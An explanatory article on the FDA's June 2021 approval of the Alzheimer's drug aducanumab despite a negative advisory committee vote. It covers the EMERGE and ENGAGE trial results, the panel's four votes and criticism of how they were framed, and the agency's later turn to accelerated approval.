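# The FDA's approval of aducanumab against its advisory committee's vote, and the resignations that followed

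## What is an FDA advisory committee, and how can a drug be approved?

Aducanumab (brand name Aduhelm) is a drug for Alzheimer's disease that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June 2021. Seven months earlier, the agency had asked an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that meets in public, to review the evidence. On the main question, ten members voted against the drug, one was uncertain and nobody voted in favour. The FDA then approved it through a different legal route, which depended on a question it had not asked the panel, and three members resigned.

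- 21 March 2019: Biogen, the drug's maker, stops its two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, because an interim analysis predicts that they will fail. In October it announces that a fuller set of data shows a benefit in EMERGE, and that it will apply for approval after all.
- 6 November 2020: The panel meets and votes against.
- 7 June 2021: The FDA approves the drug. The three resignations follow within days.

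Aducanumab is an antibody that patients receive as a monthly infusion. It binds to amyloid, a protein fragment that clumps together between nerve cells in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and removes the clumps, which are called amyloid plaque. Biogen, a Massachusetts biotechnology company, developed the drug with the Japanese drugmaker Eisai and ran two large trials to test whether removing plaque also slows the loss of memory and thinking.

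Four FDA officials who recur in the story were in a single chain of command. Billy Dunn directed the Office of Neuroscience, which handled Biogen's application. His office was part of Peter Stein's Office of New Drugs, which was part of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research. Patrizia Cavazzoni ran the center, as acting director until April 2021 and then as director. Janet Woodcock, who had led the center for many years, became acting commissioner, the head of the whole agency, in January 2021.

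### Who sits on a panel

The FDA's advisory committees owe their present form to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Congress wanted to expand and regulate the government's use of outside experts, according to KFF Health News' 2025 article *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Under the Act, the FDA explains on its website, an advisory committee is a body that an agency uses to get advice and that does not consist entirely of full-time government employees. The Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee, which considered aducanumab, dates from June 1974, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *List of standing advisory committees*. It evaluates data on the safety and effectiveness of drugs for neurological disease.

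The Secretary of Health and Human Services, the cabinet member above the FDA, appoints members and may delegate that power to the director of an FDA center. The U.S. Code requires a drug panel to include people with the training to judge the drugs it reviews, at least two specialists in the disease the drug is meant to treat, a representative of consumers, and a representative of the drug industry whose employer has no direct stake in the matter. Federal employees who work full time on administering the drug laws cannot vote. Anyone may nominate themselves or someone else.

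A committee ordinarily has nine standing members, who serve terms of one to four years. For a particular meeting, the FDA can add temporary members, such as patient representatives or specialists in a field that the standing members do not cover. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the rosters of 88 meetings on drug approvals and drug safety and found that temporary members filled half of the voting seats. The FDA therefore chooses many of its advisers meeting by meeting, but the study found little evidence that it favors people likely to agree with it. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's later action slightly more often than the majority view among standing members did, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

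Conflicts of interest are the main reason members miss meetings. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Advisory Committee Membership*, most members serve as "Special Government Employees" and are paid for each meeting day. They are therefore subject to the federal law that bars government employees from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. A member with such an interest must step aside, or recuse themselves, unless the FDA grants a waiver because it needs their expertise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 15 recusals and one financial waiver across the meetings of one FDA committee that it examined. In seven other instances, the FDA let members take part although their circumstances might have looked like a conflict. GAO also found that the FDA does not tell the public how it decides whether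 a member has a conflict.

A patient or consumer representative may belong to an advocacy group that takes money from drugmakers, and federal ethics law does not treat this as a reason for recusal. HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) describes a study of nearly 240 meetings between 2013 and 2022. The committee for nervous system drugs stood out because its consumer representative had a link to such a group at 89% of its meetings. The study's lead author, Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California, thinks it reasonable to ask whether such ties affect how representatives vote. That is a fair concern about panels in general, but it does little to explain the aducanumab vote, since one would expect industry money to pull a panel towards approval.

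### From the question to the vote

Whether to hold a meeting is mostly up to the FDA, and usually to the director of the division that reviews the drug. The U.S. Code, as in force in December 2025, limits this discretion for drugs whose active moiety (roughly, the part of the molecule that produces the medical effect) the FDA has never approved, and for biological products, such as antibodies, whose active ingredient it has never approved. The FDA must either refer such a product to an advisory committee before approving it or summarise its reasons for not doing so in the action letter, which announces its decision on the application.

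This duty is light, because the FDA can satisfy it with a written explanation. Carome (2022), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, reports a study by researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard. It found that the FDA had first sent to a panel 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010 and 59% of those it approved in 2011. The share was 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021. Carome calls this an abuse of the agency's discretion and wants Congress to curtail it. The percentages alone can't settle whether it is an abuse, because they don't show how many of the unreferred drugs raised a question that outsiders could have helped answer. But by 2021 it was unusual for a newly approved drug to have gone before a panel. The FDA now calls its panels mainly for important new types of medicine and for difficult decisions, and aducanumab involved both.

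The referral duty also doesn't specify what the FDA must ask, or require the agency to return to the panel if it starts to consider approval on other grounds after the meeting. This matters for aducanumab because the FDA controls the agenda. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a designated federal employee must call each committee meeting or approve it in advance, and must also approve the agenda. The committee's report then answers "the specific issues or questions which the Commissioner has addressed" to it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Advice and recommendations in writing*). In practice, FDA staff draft the questions. Members do complain about the wording, and they can say whatever they like in discussion, but they vote on the agency's question, and newspapers report that vote. The Harvard researchers whom Carome cites found that the FDA's phrasing of these questions varied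 widely, and that some questions never directly addressed whether the agency should approve the drug.

The FDA announces each advisory committee meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least 15 days ahead. At the meeting, the company and the agency's reviewers present their interpretations of the data, and the members question them. Every meeting must include an open public hearing, where any interested person may speak or submit a statement. Patients and their families often do so when the disease is grave. After the discussion, the members vote simultaneously, so that no one's vote influences another's, and then explain their votes for the record. The industry representative takes part in the discussion but has no vote.

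Then the decision goes back to the agency. The Commissioner has "sole discretion" over what to do about any matter that a committee has considered, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's vote, but it usually does what the majority recommended (in about 85% of the votes that Chaudhry and colleagues examined).

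The FDA does have to give some explanation. Within 90 days of a panel's recommendation, the responsible official must review the panel's conclusions and notify "the affected persons" of the final decision, or of the reasons why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the reasons for any final decision, but the provision doesn't require a reply to the panel. A separate provision, more helpful to outsiders, requires the FDA to publish its review documents within 30 days of approving a new kind of drug. These include a summary review that records disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Much of what the public knows about the argument inside the FDA over aducanumab comes from such documents.

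How much the FDA wants this advice depends on who leads it. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, said that the FDA "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. He thought them redundant now that the agency was publishing its complete response letters, which formally decline to approve an application. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, answered that the public learns of a decision from such a letter only after it is made, while a meeting invites comment beforehand. Lurie's argument is stronger, and publishing refusals doesn't help when the FDA approves a drug. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* describes panels again voting on single products by the summer of 2026, after a change of commissioner. On 30 September the FDA (2026) opened a nationwide search for new members.

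### Two routes to approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show that it is safe and that there is "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress added the second requirement in 1962. Substantial evidence means evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. A well-controlled trial makes a sound comparison, typically between patients who get the drug and similar patients who get a placebo, so that the difference between the groups can be attributed to the drug. The FDA has traditionally read the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two such trials, because a single success may be a fluke. Since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence from elsewhere. Aducanumab was a borderline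 case under this standard because one large trial looked favourable and another did not.

The standard leaves open what kind of effect the trials must demonstrate, and here the two routes part.

For traditional approval, a drug must help patients feel better, function better or live longer. The FDA also accepts an effect on a validated surrogate, a measure that earlier research has firmly tied to one of these benefits. Blood pressure is the standard example, since decades of trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

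Accelerated approval dates from 1992 and grew out of the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying before trials could finish. It relies on surrogate endpoints, which are laboratory or imaging measures that researchers use in place of a direct measure of benefit, and it accepts surrogates with weaker evidence behind them than regular approval requires. For example, a trial may need years to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, but scans can show within months whether their tumours are shrinking. Patients whose tumours shrink will plausibly live longer, but this isn't certain, because the tumour may grow back in a form that resists the drug, or the side effects may do as much harm as the shrinkage does good. Cancer drugs often take the accelerated route, partly because such measures are available for them, as the FDA notes in its guidance to companies.

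Under the legal test, which the FDA quotes in draft guidance on the programme, the disease must be serious or life-threatening. The drug must have an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", or on a clinical measure that trials can capture earlier than death or irreversible harm. The agency must also consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments.

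| | Traditional approval | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs qualify | Any | Drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases |
| What the trials must show | A benefit to patients, or an effect on a measure already accepted as standing for one | An effect on a surrogate endpoint reasonably likely to predict a benefit, or on an early clinical measure |
| In the cancer example | Patients live longer | Tumours shrink |
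| What the company owes afterwards | No further proof of benefit, though the FDA may require safety studies | A further trial to confirm the benefit |

For accelerated approval, a company must still provide substantial evidence that its drug affects a surrogate, and that evidence can leave no reasonable doubt that the drug shrinks tumours, for example, or clears plaque. The law requires only a reasonable likelihood that this effect will help patients. The common description of accelerated approval as approval on weaker evidence is therefore imprecise. Whether a benefit is "reasonably likely" is a judgement about biology that no formula can turn into a number, and experts who agree on every figure in a trial can still disagree about it.

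Accelerated approval carries an accepted risk that a later trial won't confirm the drug's benefit. Slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2022), a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA's work, include the point that uncertainty "by definition means that not every study will confirm benefit". If the later trial succeeds, the drug moves to traditional approval. If it fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug, but withdrawal isn't automatic.

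Accelerated approval therefore works only if the company runs the later trial reasonably soon, because patients take the drug, and they or their insurers pay for it, in the meantime. Companies have often been slow, and BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?* lists long delays among the main complaints against the programme. In December 2022, a year and a half after the FDA approved aducanumab, Congress gave the agency explicit power to require that the trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, or by a set date afterwards.

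## What was the panel asked in November 2020, and how did it vote?

On 6 November 2020, the FDA asked the panel to vote on four questions about aducanumab, none of which was whether to approve the drug. The fourth was whether to treat the one favourable trial as the main evidence that aducanumab works. Ten members voted no and one voted uncertain. The problem for the members was that Biogen had run two trials of the same design, and the other one showed no benefit at the high dose.

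### Two trials, one design

EMERGE (Study 302 in the FDA's papers) and ENGAGE (Study 301) followed the same plan, which the FDA (2021) described in the memo explaining its eventual decision. Biogen recruited people aged 50 to 85 who had early symptoms of Alzheimer's disease and whose brain scans showed amyloid plaque. About four in five had mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia, and the rest had mild dementia. EMERGE had 1,638 patients and ENGAGE had 1,653. Each trial randomly assigned a third of its patients to a low dose of aducanumab, a third to a high dose and a third to a placebo, for about a year and a half. Both trials were double-blind, so neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was getting the drug.

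The main measure was the change after 78 weeks on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes, or CDR-SB. A clinician interviews the patient and someone close to them, then scores six areas, such as memory, judgement and personal care. Totals run from 0 to 18, and higher scores are worse. Patients entered the trials at about 2.5 on average. Biogen planned for 450 patients in each group, to give each trial roughly a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point between drug and placebo.

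### The halt in March 2019

Long trials often include a futility analysis, which uses partial data to judge whether the trial is worth finishing. An independent committee ran one for EMERGE and ENGAGE when about half the patients had had time to complete 78 weeks. It estimated each trial's conditional power, the chance that the finished trial would show a statistically significant benefit, given the results so far and an assumption about the results still to come. Under Biogen's plan, the trials were futile if this chance was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The data up to 26 December 2018 met that criterion, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019.

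The formula's weak point was its assumption that the remaining patients in each trial would show the average effect across both. That is reasonable when two identical trials are producing similar results, but these two trials diverged, so ENGAGE's poor results lowered the forecast for EMERGE.

Patients had also continued to receive infusions and assessments between December and March. When Biogen applied its original method of analysis to all the data collected up to 20 March, EMERGE showed a statistically significant benefit at the high dose and ENGAGE did not. In June 2019, Biogen and the FDA's neurology division agreed that it would have been better not to declare futility. On 2 July they began a "Collaborative Workstream", according to a meeting record in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). By late October they had agreed that stopping the trials early had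 not made the results uninterpretable.

Biogen had fixed EMERGE's main analysis in advance, so it would be unfair to call the result itself a product of data-dredging. Stopping the trial early did reduce the data available, and only 299 of the 547 high-dose patients and 288 of the 548 on placebo had a CDR-SB score at 78 weeks. Among patients who had had time to finish, the benefit was still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.037). Biogen and the FDA did, however, work out their explanation for ENGAGE's failure after seeing the data.

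### What the trials found

The FDA's memo gives these results for CDR-SB at 78 weeks. A negative difference means that patients on the drug declined less.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.74 points | 1.56 points |
| Average worsening on the high dose | 1.35 points | 1.59 points |
| High dose compared with placebo | −0.39 (22% less decline) | +0.03 (2% more decline) |
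| 95% confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to +0.33 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |
| Low dose compared with placebo | −0.26 (15% less decline), p = 0.090 | −0.18 (12% less decline), p = 0.225 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. By convention, a result below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, and only the high dose in EMERGE met that threshold. EMERGE's high-dose patients also did better than the placebo group on all three secondary scales, with 27% less decline on a longer test of cognition and 40% less on a measure of everyday activities. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients declined 11% and 18% less on those two scales, but chance could easily explain these differences.

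Even in EMERGE, the average benefit was only 0.39 points on the CDR-SB. The scale is scored in half-point steps, so this was less than the smallest change a clinician can record in one patient. The FDA nevertheless considered it clinically meaningful.

EMERGE may be a false positive, ENGAGE may be a false negative, or the drug's true effect may lie between the two results. Both kinds of error are fairly common. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat placebo in a single trial at the usual significance threshold, and about a 5% chance of doing so in at least one of two trials. A trial with 90% power misses a real effect of the planned size one time in ten, and more often if the effect is smaller or the trial ends early.

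But ENGAGE was not a near miss, because its confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the trial's data reasonably well, stops at a benefit of 0.26 points, well short of the 0.39 that EMERGE found. EMERGE's interval starts at a benefit of 0.09, so only a true benefit between about 0.09 and 0.26 points fits both trials. Averaging the two high-dose results, weighted by precision, gives a benefit of roughly 0.17 points, with an interval from 0.38 points better than placebo to 0.04 points worse. That suggests a small benefit but doesn't rule out no benefit, and it is much weaker evidence than the two successful trials the FDA has traditionally wanted.

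### Did ENGAGE's patients get too little of the drug?

The case for trusting EMERGE over ENGAGE depended on finding something that had gone wrong in ENGAGE, and the main candidate was the dose.

Aducanumab's main side effect is swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which are visible on scans. Swelling occurred in 35% of patients on the full dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, compared with 3% on placebo. The risk is higher in people with a gene variant called ApoE ε4, which also raises the risk of Alzheimer's. About two-thirds of the patients carried it. As a precaution, Biogen at first limited carriers in the high-dose group to 6 mg/kg. Another group of carriers in PRIME, the smaller early trial, then seemed to tolerate a gradual increase to 10 mg/kg better than starting at the full dose, so Biogen amended the large trials' protocol to allow carriers the full dose too.

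On this account, ENGAGE's high-dose patients had received less of the full dose by the time the trials stopped. The FDA's exploratory analyses gave the idea some support, since ENGAGE patients who had received more of the 10 mg/kg dose did about as well as EMERGE patients with similar exposure. But the agency judged lower dosing to be only a small contributor to the gap. It thought bad luck also contributed, because ENGAGE's high-dose group happened to include more patients whose disease progressed unusually fast, and a few such patients can shift an average considerably.

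Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start. Patients who go on to receive the most drug are the ones who tolerated it, stayed in the trial and joined at the right time, and they may differ from the rest in ways that affect their decline. Scott Emerson, a University of Washington biostatistician and voting member of the panel, later taught a course on aducanumab that covers the danger of selecting patients by something that happened after randomisation (*A Case Study of Statistical Randomized Clinical Trial (RCT) Design*, 2022). At the meeting he made the point with a joke about the "Texas sharpshooter", who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes, as Fierce Biotech reported. The dose explanation may still be right, but anyone who searches a failed trial hard enough will usually find a group of patients who did well, and only a new trial can show whether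 the pattern is real.

### The FDA's reviewers disagreed

Kevin Krudys, the FDA's clinical reviewer, and Tristan Massie, its statistical reviewer, reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Krudys considered EMERGE a "robust and exceptionally persuasive study" and recommended approval. He accepted that ENGAGE was negative and added nothing to the evidence of benefit, but thought the exploratory analyses explained enough of its result that it didn't detract from EMERGE. The agency's clinical pharmacologists agreed with him. They simulated the trials assuming aducanumab was no better than placebo, and concluded that the overall pattern of results would then be practically impossible.

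Massie recommended against approval. He considered only the analyses that Biogen had specified in advance and that randomisation supported to be valid, and in those, one trial supported the drug and one counted against it. He thought that exploring the ENGAGE data afterwards could not produce a conclusion of equal weight. His team leader and his division's deputy director and director concurred with his review.

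Massie also offered an explanation for EMERGE's success. Among carriers who came under the amended protocol, the high-dose patients did slightly worse than earlier high-dose patients, despite receiving a higher dose. The placebo patients did much worse than earlier placebo patients. Massie told the panel that unusually poor results in the placebo group, rather than the drug, might have created the difference. According to the FDA memo, the panel members seemed to find this argument persuasive.

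Krudys's answer in the clinical review is strong. High-dose patients did better than placebo patients by 0.35 points before the amendment and by 0.38 points after it, so the later placebo patients can't have produced the overall result. But the same figures fit poorly with the dose explanation. If the full dose mattered as much as that explanation suggests, the gap in EMERGE should have widened noticeably once carriers began to receive it, and it barely changed. Krudys himself thought the amendment was a poor place to divide the data because more of the later patients lacked final scores, which is a reason for caution about both inferences.

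Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues reviewed the disagreement in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* and found fault with both sides. They concluded that Massie's review was wrong on several important points, including the placebo decline, and that missing data and unblinding were unlikely to have biased the results. They also thought Krudys went too far in saying that ENGAGE did not detract from EMERGE. That division of blame seems right, because Massie's main objection did not depend on his mistaken theory about the placebo group.

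### A briefing document with two authors

Before a meeting, panel members usually receive separate briefing documents on the evidence from the company and the FDA, which they can compare. For aducanumab they received a single document, which Emerson's reading list describes as "combined Sponsor and FDA". It contained both the favourable clinical review and the critical statistical one. Some members found it hard to separate the FDA's perspective from Biogen's, according to Oakes's report for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (2020).

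A joint document can save members from reading the same trial description twice, but they lose an independent account of the weaknesses in the company's case, which is a large part of what they need from the agency. Massie's review described those weaknesses, while the clinical side of the FDA argued Biogen's case with Biogen. A month after the meeting, Public Citizen (2020) wrote to the FDA that such collaborations could undermine the integrity of its reviews and had done so with aducanumab.

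Before the vote, the FDA had written that Biogen had provided "substantial evidence of effectiveness to support approval" in EMERGE, according to Drug Discovery and Development. Biogen's share price rose by almost a third in the days before the meeting, from $247.66 to $328.90.

### Who voted, and what they heard

Eleven people had a vote: seven standing members and four temporary ones, according to the FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2020). Nathan Fountain, an epilepsy specialist at the University of Virginia, was in the chair. Besides Emerson, the voters included:

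- Richard Kryscio, a biostatistician at the University of Kentucky
- Caleb Alexander, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins who studies drug safety
- Aaron Kesselheim, a physician and lawyer at Harvard Medical School
- Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis
- Madhav Thambisetty, who led a neuroscience research group at the National Institute on Aging
- Chiadi Onyike, a geriatric psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins

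The other voters were a Parkinson's specialist, a consumer representative who was a hospital's chief nurse, and a patient representative from the Parkinson's Foundation. Michael Gold of the drugmaker AbbVie was the industry representative.

Only a minority of the panel's members worked mainly on dementia, and David Knopman, an Alzheimer's specialist and standing member, had recused himself. Most of the dispute was about how to interpret two conflicting trials, and the panel was well equipped for that because it included two biostatisticians and an expert on drug evidence. Having so few dementia specialists would have been a serious defect if the dispute had been mainly about the biology of the disease or the care of patients.

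Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office, led the meeting for the agency. In its presentation the FDA argued, much as Krudys's review did, that EMERGE was a large, sound trial whose results agreed across scales that measure different things, that PRIME pointed in the same direction, and that ENGAGE's failure had at least a partial explanation. The agency's chief reviewer called Biogen's data "exceptionally persuasive", "strongly positive" and "robust" (Medical Xpress, 2020). An FDA statistician then described flaws and inconsistencies in the data. Alexander told the agency that it felt as if "the audio and video on TV are out of sync".

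Alzheimer's patients needed a better treatment. The FDA estimated that over six million Americans had Alzheimer's dementia, and it had not approved a new kind of drug for the disease since 2003. The existing drugs ease symptoms for a while. In a comment on the Science Media Centre's website, the charity Alzheimer's Research UK said that patients at the public hearing spoke "powerfully and movingly" about what the disease had done to them and sometimes to several generations of their families. Their testimony was good evidence of how much they would value an effective drug, but it could not show whether aducanumab worked.

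Other speakers opposed approval. Diana Zuckerman runs the National Center for Health Research, a think tank that takes no money from the makers of medical products. In *NCHR Statement at FDA Alzheimer's Advisory Committee Meeting On Aducanumab* (Zuckerman, 2020), she shared Massie's doubts and raised the problem of unblinding. Brain swelling was so much more common on the drug that patients or their doctors might guess who was receiving it. Such guesses could bias CDR-SB scores, which depend partly on what patients and their families report. Biogen had tried to protect the ratings by having separate clinicians do them and forbidding the treating doctors to discuss side effects with those clinicians. The FDA's later analyses suggested that unblinding did not explain why EMERGE and ENGAGE differed.

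The panel met online, without video. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, criticized the format as badly suited to such a contentious meeting. Members couldn't see one another's reactions, and it is harder to talk through a disagreement by voice alone. There is no sign that the format decided the outcome, given how lopsided the final vote was.

### The four votes

The FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) open with the legal standard, under which one large trial may replace the usual two if its evidence is about as strong. Such a trial would typically show consistent effects on several distinct measures, and brain scans or other biological markers could strengthen its evidence. This standard was the legal argument for relying on EMERGE. The panel voted four times, discussing each subject before voting on it, and members could answer yes, no or uncertain.

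The FDA first asked whether EMERGE, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301 [ENGAGE]", provided "strong evidence that supports the effectiveness of aducanumab". One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain, according to Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee's Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (2020). The vote was surprisingly harsh, given that EMERGE had met its main goal. Some members may have voted no because they found the trial weak even by itself, and others because they were unwilling to disregard ENGAGE, but the tally doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

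The panel next voted on whether PRIME (Study 103) provided "supportive evidence of the effectiveness of aducanumab". No members voted yes, seven voted no and four were uncertain.

Biogen had designed PRIME, a trial of 197 patients, mainly to test the safety of several doses. After about a year, patients on a fixed dose of 10 mg/kg had declined 1.26 points less on CDR-SB than those on placebo, or 67% less (p = 0.025). That is more than three times the effect in EMERGE. But that result depends on just 23 high-dose patients with a score at that point, and the analysis did not correct for the number of doses and scales Biogen compared. The placebo patients came from groups that had joined at different times, and had started with milder disease.

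Panel members objected to the FDA's use of PRIME, a dose-finding study, to support the one positive large trial, according to the Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* They had good reason to object. Companies follow up the small trials that look most promising, so these trials tend to overstate a drug's effect, and larger trials are run to find out by how much. PRIME had already helped Biogen choose the doses for the larger trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, so it was a poor basis for deciding between them when their results conflicted.

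The third question was whether Biogen had presented "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect on Alzheimer's disease pathophysiology", meaning strong evidence that the drug affected the underlying disease process. Five members voted yes, none voted no and six were uncertain, the most favourable result of the day. Biogen's statement and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* give the same tally.

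Scans of 488 patients in EMERGE and 585 in ENGAGE showed large reductions in plaque, which grew with dose and time. But the FDA had asked about the disease process as a whole, including tau, a protein that forms tangles inside nerve cells, and damage to the nerve cells. The evidence on tau and nerve cell damage was thin. In EMERGE, the spinal-fluid results for tau came from 78 patients, and in ENGAGE, the 53 patients tested for it showed no statistically significant change. This may be why so many members were uncertain, even though the drug plainly removed plaque.

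A yes vote on this question also didn't imply that the drug helps patients. In ENGAGE, the high dose cleared about five-sixths as much plaque as in EMERGE, but patients who received it did no better on CDR-SB than those on placebo.

Finally, the FDA asked whether, in light of PRIME, the biological effects and the exploratory analyses of both large trials, it was "reasonable to consider Study 302 [EMERGE] as primary evidence of effectiveness". Nobody voted yes, ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

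| Subject of the vote | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE, ignoring ENGAGE, as strong evidence | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| PRIME as supportive evidence | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Strong evidence of an effect on the disease's biology | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| EMERGE as primary evidence, considering everything | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The panel's main reason was that EMERGE could not be considered separately from its unsuccessful sister trial, as the Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab Falls Hard At Panel Review* summarised it. Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, a letter to Fountain, also attributed the vote largely to the conflict between the two trials.

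Alexander, Emerson and Kesselheim set out the reasoning in the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2021, while the FDA was still deciding. NeurologyLive quoted them as seeing "no reason to favor the trial with the positive signal" over the one that was negative at both doses. They also held that the original finding of futility had been correct, which is less convincing because the forecast assumed that the two trials would show similar effects, and they did not. But the case against approval doesn't depend on that claim, because if Biogen had never stopped the trials early and had obtained the same results, it would still have had one success and one failure from the same design.

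### Objections to the questions

Panel members criticised the FDA as well as the drug. Oakes described a "resounding thumbs down" on aducanumab and on the agency's framing of the questions. The Pink Sheet reported that members called the FDA's analysis "terrifically one-sided" and complained that contrary findings by the agency's own statistician had received too little attention. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020) also reported accusations that the FDA had presented the analyses in a biased way.

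The order and wording of the questions help explain the complaint about framing. The FDA first asked members to judge EMERGE, the favourable trial, without regard to ENGAGE, the unfavourable one. It then asked about PRIME and the biological effects, and turned to ENGAGE only at the end, when a member who had answered yes three times would have found it awkward to answer no. The final question also opened with "the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", although Massie disputed that those analyses had provided any. The accompanying discussion was about whether ENGAGE "precludes independent consideration" of EMERGE. This required doubters to show why the failed trial should count, although every trial is normally presumed to count.

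In the FDA's defence, it did ask about the evidence as a whole, and it stated plainly that ENGAGE "was a negative study". Breaking a hard judgement into steps can help a panel think and lets the agency see where its advisers disagree. The votes on PRIME and on biology are more informative than a single yes or no would have been. The stronger criticisms concern the order of the questions and the assumptions in the last one. If the wording did push members towards yes, it had little effect on their votes.

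The outcome surprised many people. Gutis (2020), in *Aducanumab Setback?*, called it "an unexpected twist". Pentara Corporation, a statistics consultancy, wrote in a comment on Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* that it had never listened to a more unusual advisory committee meeting. It was struck most by the "complete disconnect" between the FDA's clinical and statistical interpretations, because the clinical interpretation is normally based on the statistics.

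### What the 10 to 0 vote covered

News reports often described the last vote as a recommendation on approval. NeurologyLive, for example, wrote that the panel had voted not to recommend approval. This shorthand is fair for traditional approval. The FDA had offered EMERGE as the primary evidence, PRIME was too small to replace it, and ENGAGE was negative, so once the panel rejected EMERGE in that role, the application lacked adequate evidence of effectiveness.

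The panel voted on less than the headlines suggested. None of the four questions used the law's phrase "substantial evidence", although the FDA had explained it at the top of the page. Members also did not vote on whether aducanumab was safe enough, or whether its possible benefits outweighed the brain swelling. A member could consistently have voted no on EMERGE while believing that desperate patients should be able to try the drug, or that it probably worked but Biogen had failed to prove it.

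The panel didn't vote on amyloid as a surrogate endpoint either. The third question came closest, but it covered only whether the drug changes the disease process. For accelerated approval, the FDA would have needed to ask whether removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. Dunn acknowledges in his letter that the meeting did not directly discuss accelerated approval because it focused on evidence of clinical benefit. The agency had "expressly disavowed the pathway" that day, according to the Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question*, so members had no reason to prepare an opinion on it.

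## How did the FDA come to approve the drug by another route?

The FDA turned to accelerated approval in April 2021, after a council of its own experts had reacted unfavourably to the case for traditional approval. It told Biogen about the new route three weeks later and approved the drug on 7 June. The FDA never asked its advisory committee about accelerated approval, and agency officials did not say why when they explained their decision.

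Much of what follows comes from two official investigations. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, took 18 months and drew on more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), from the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, compares aducanumab with 23 other accelerated approvals.

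### What Dunn told the panel about amyloid

At the November meeting, Dunn told the members that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, citing the official transcript, found no further discussion of whether the agency might do so. Members could take the brain scans as a sign that aducanumab affected the disease, but not as a substitute for evidence that it helped patients.

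In its February 2018 guidance to drug companies on early Alzheimer's disease, the FDA also wrote that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on a measure such as amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. That is the standard for accelerated approval, and the agency's public position was that amyloid did not meet it. The guidance had not changed when the FDA approved aducanumab.

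So critics are right that the FDA steered the panel away from the question on which the approval later rested, but there is much less reason to think it did so knowingly. The House committees found no sign that the agency seriously considered accelerated approval before 7 April 2021, five months after the meeting. If that is correct, Dunn accurately described the FDA's position in November.

Accelerated approval was already one of several options under consideration when the FDA met Biogen on 14 June 2019, almost 17 months before the panel convened. Minutes from the following month, released by the U.S. House of Representatives, mention five options "proposed by the Agency". The FDA could have asked the panel about accelerated approval as a fallback. Instead, Dunn's statement discouraged members from raising it themselves.

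### The decision date moves to June

The FDA was due to decide by 7 March 2021, but it postponed the decision by three months to consider new analyses it had asked Biogen to submit. According to Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab*, the panel's members had neither seen these analyses nor been asked to evaluate them. Alexander doubted that the analyses would matter, because he thought no amount of analysis after the fact could replace a well-run trial.

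Meanwhile, the FDA still had to deal with the disagreement between its clinical and statistical reviewers, which it had not settled before the panel met. In October 2020 Dunn had concluded that he could not resolve it without delaying the meeting, according to the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. The statisticians had at first taken part in the joint working group with Biogen, but their colleagues stopped inviting them in about October 2019, after they raised concerns about the analyses.

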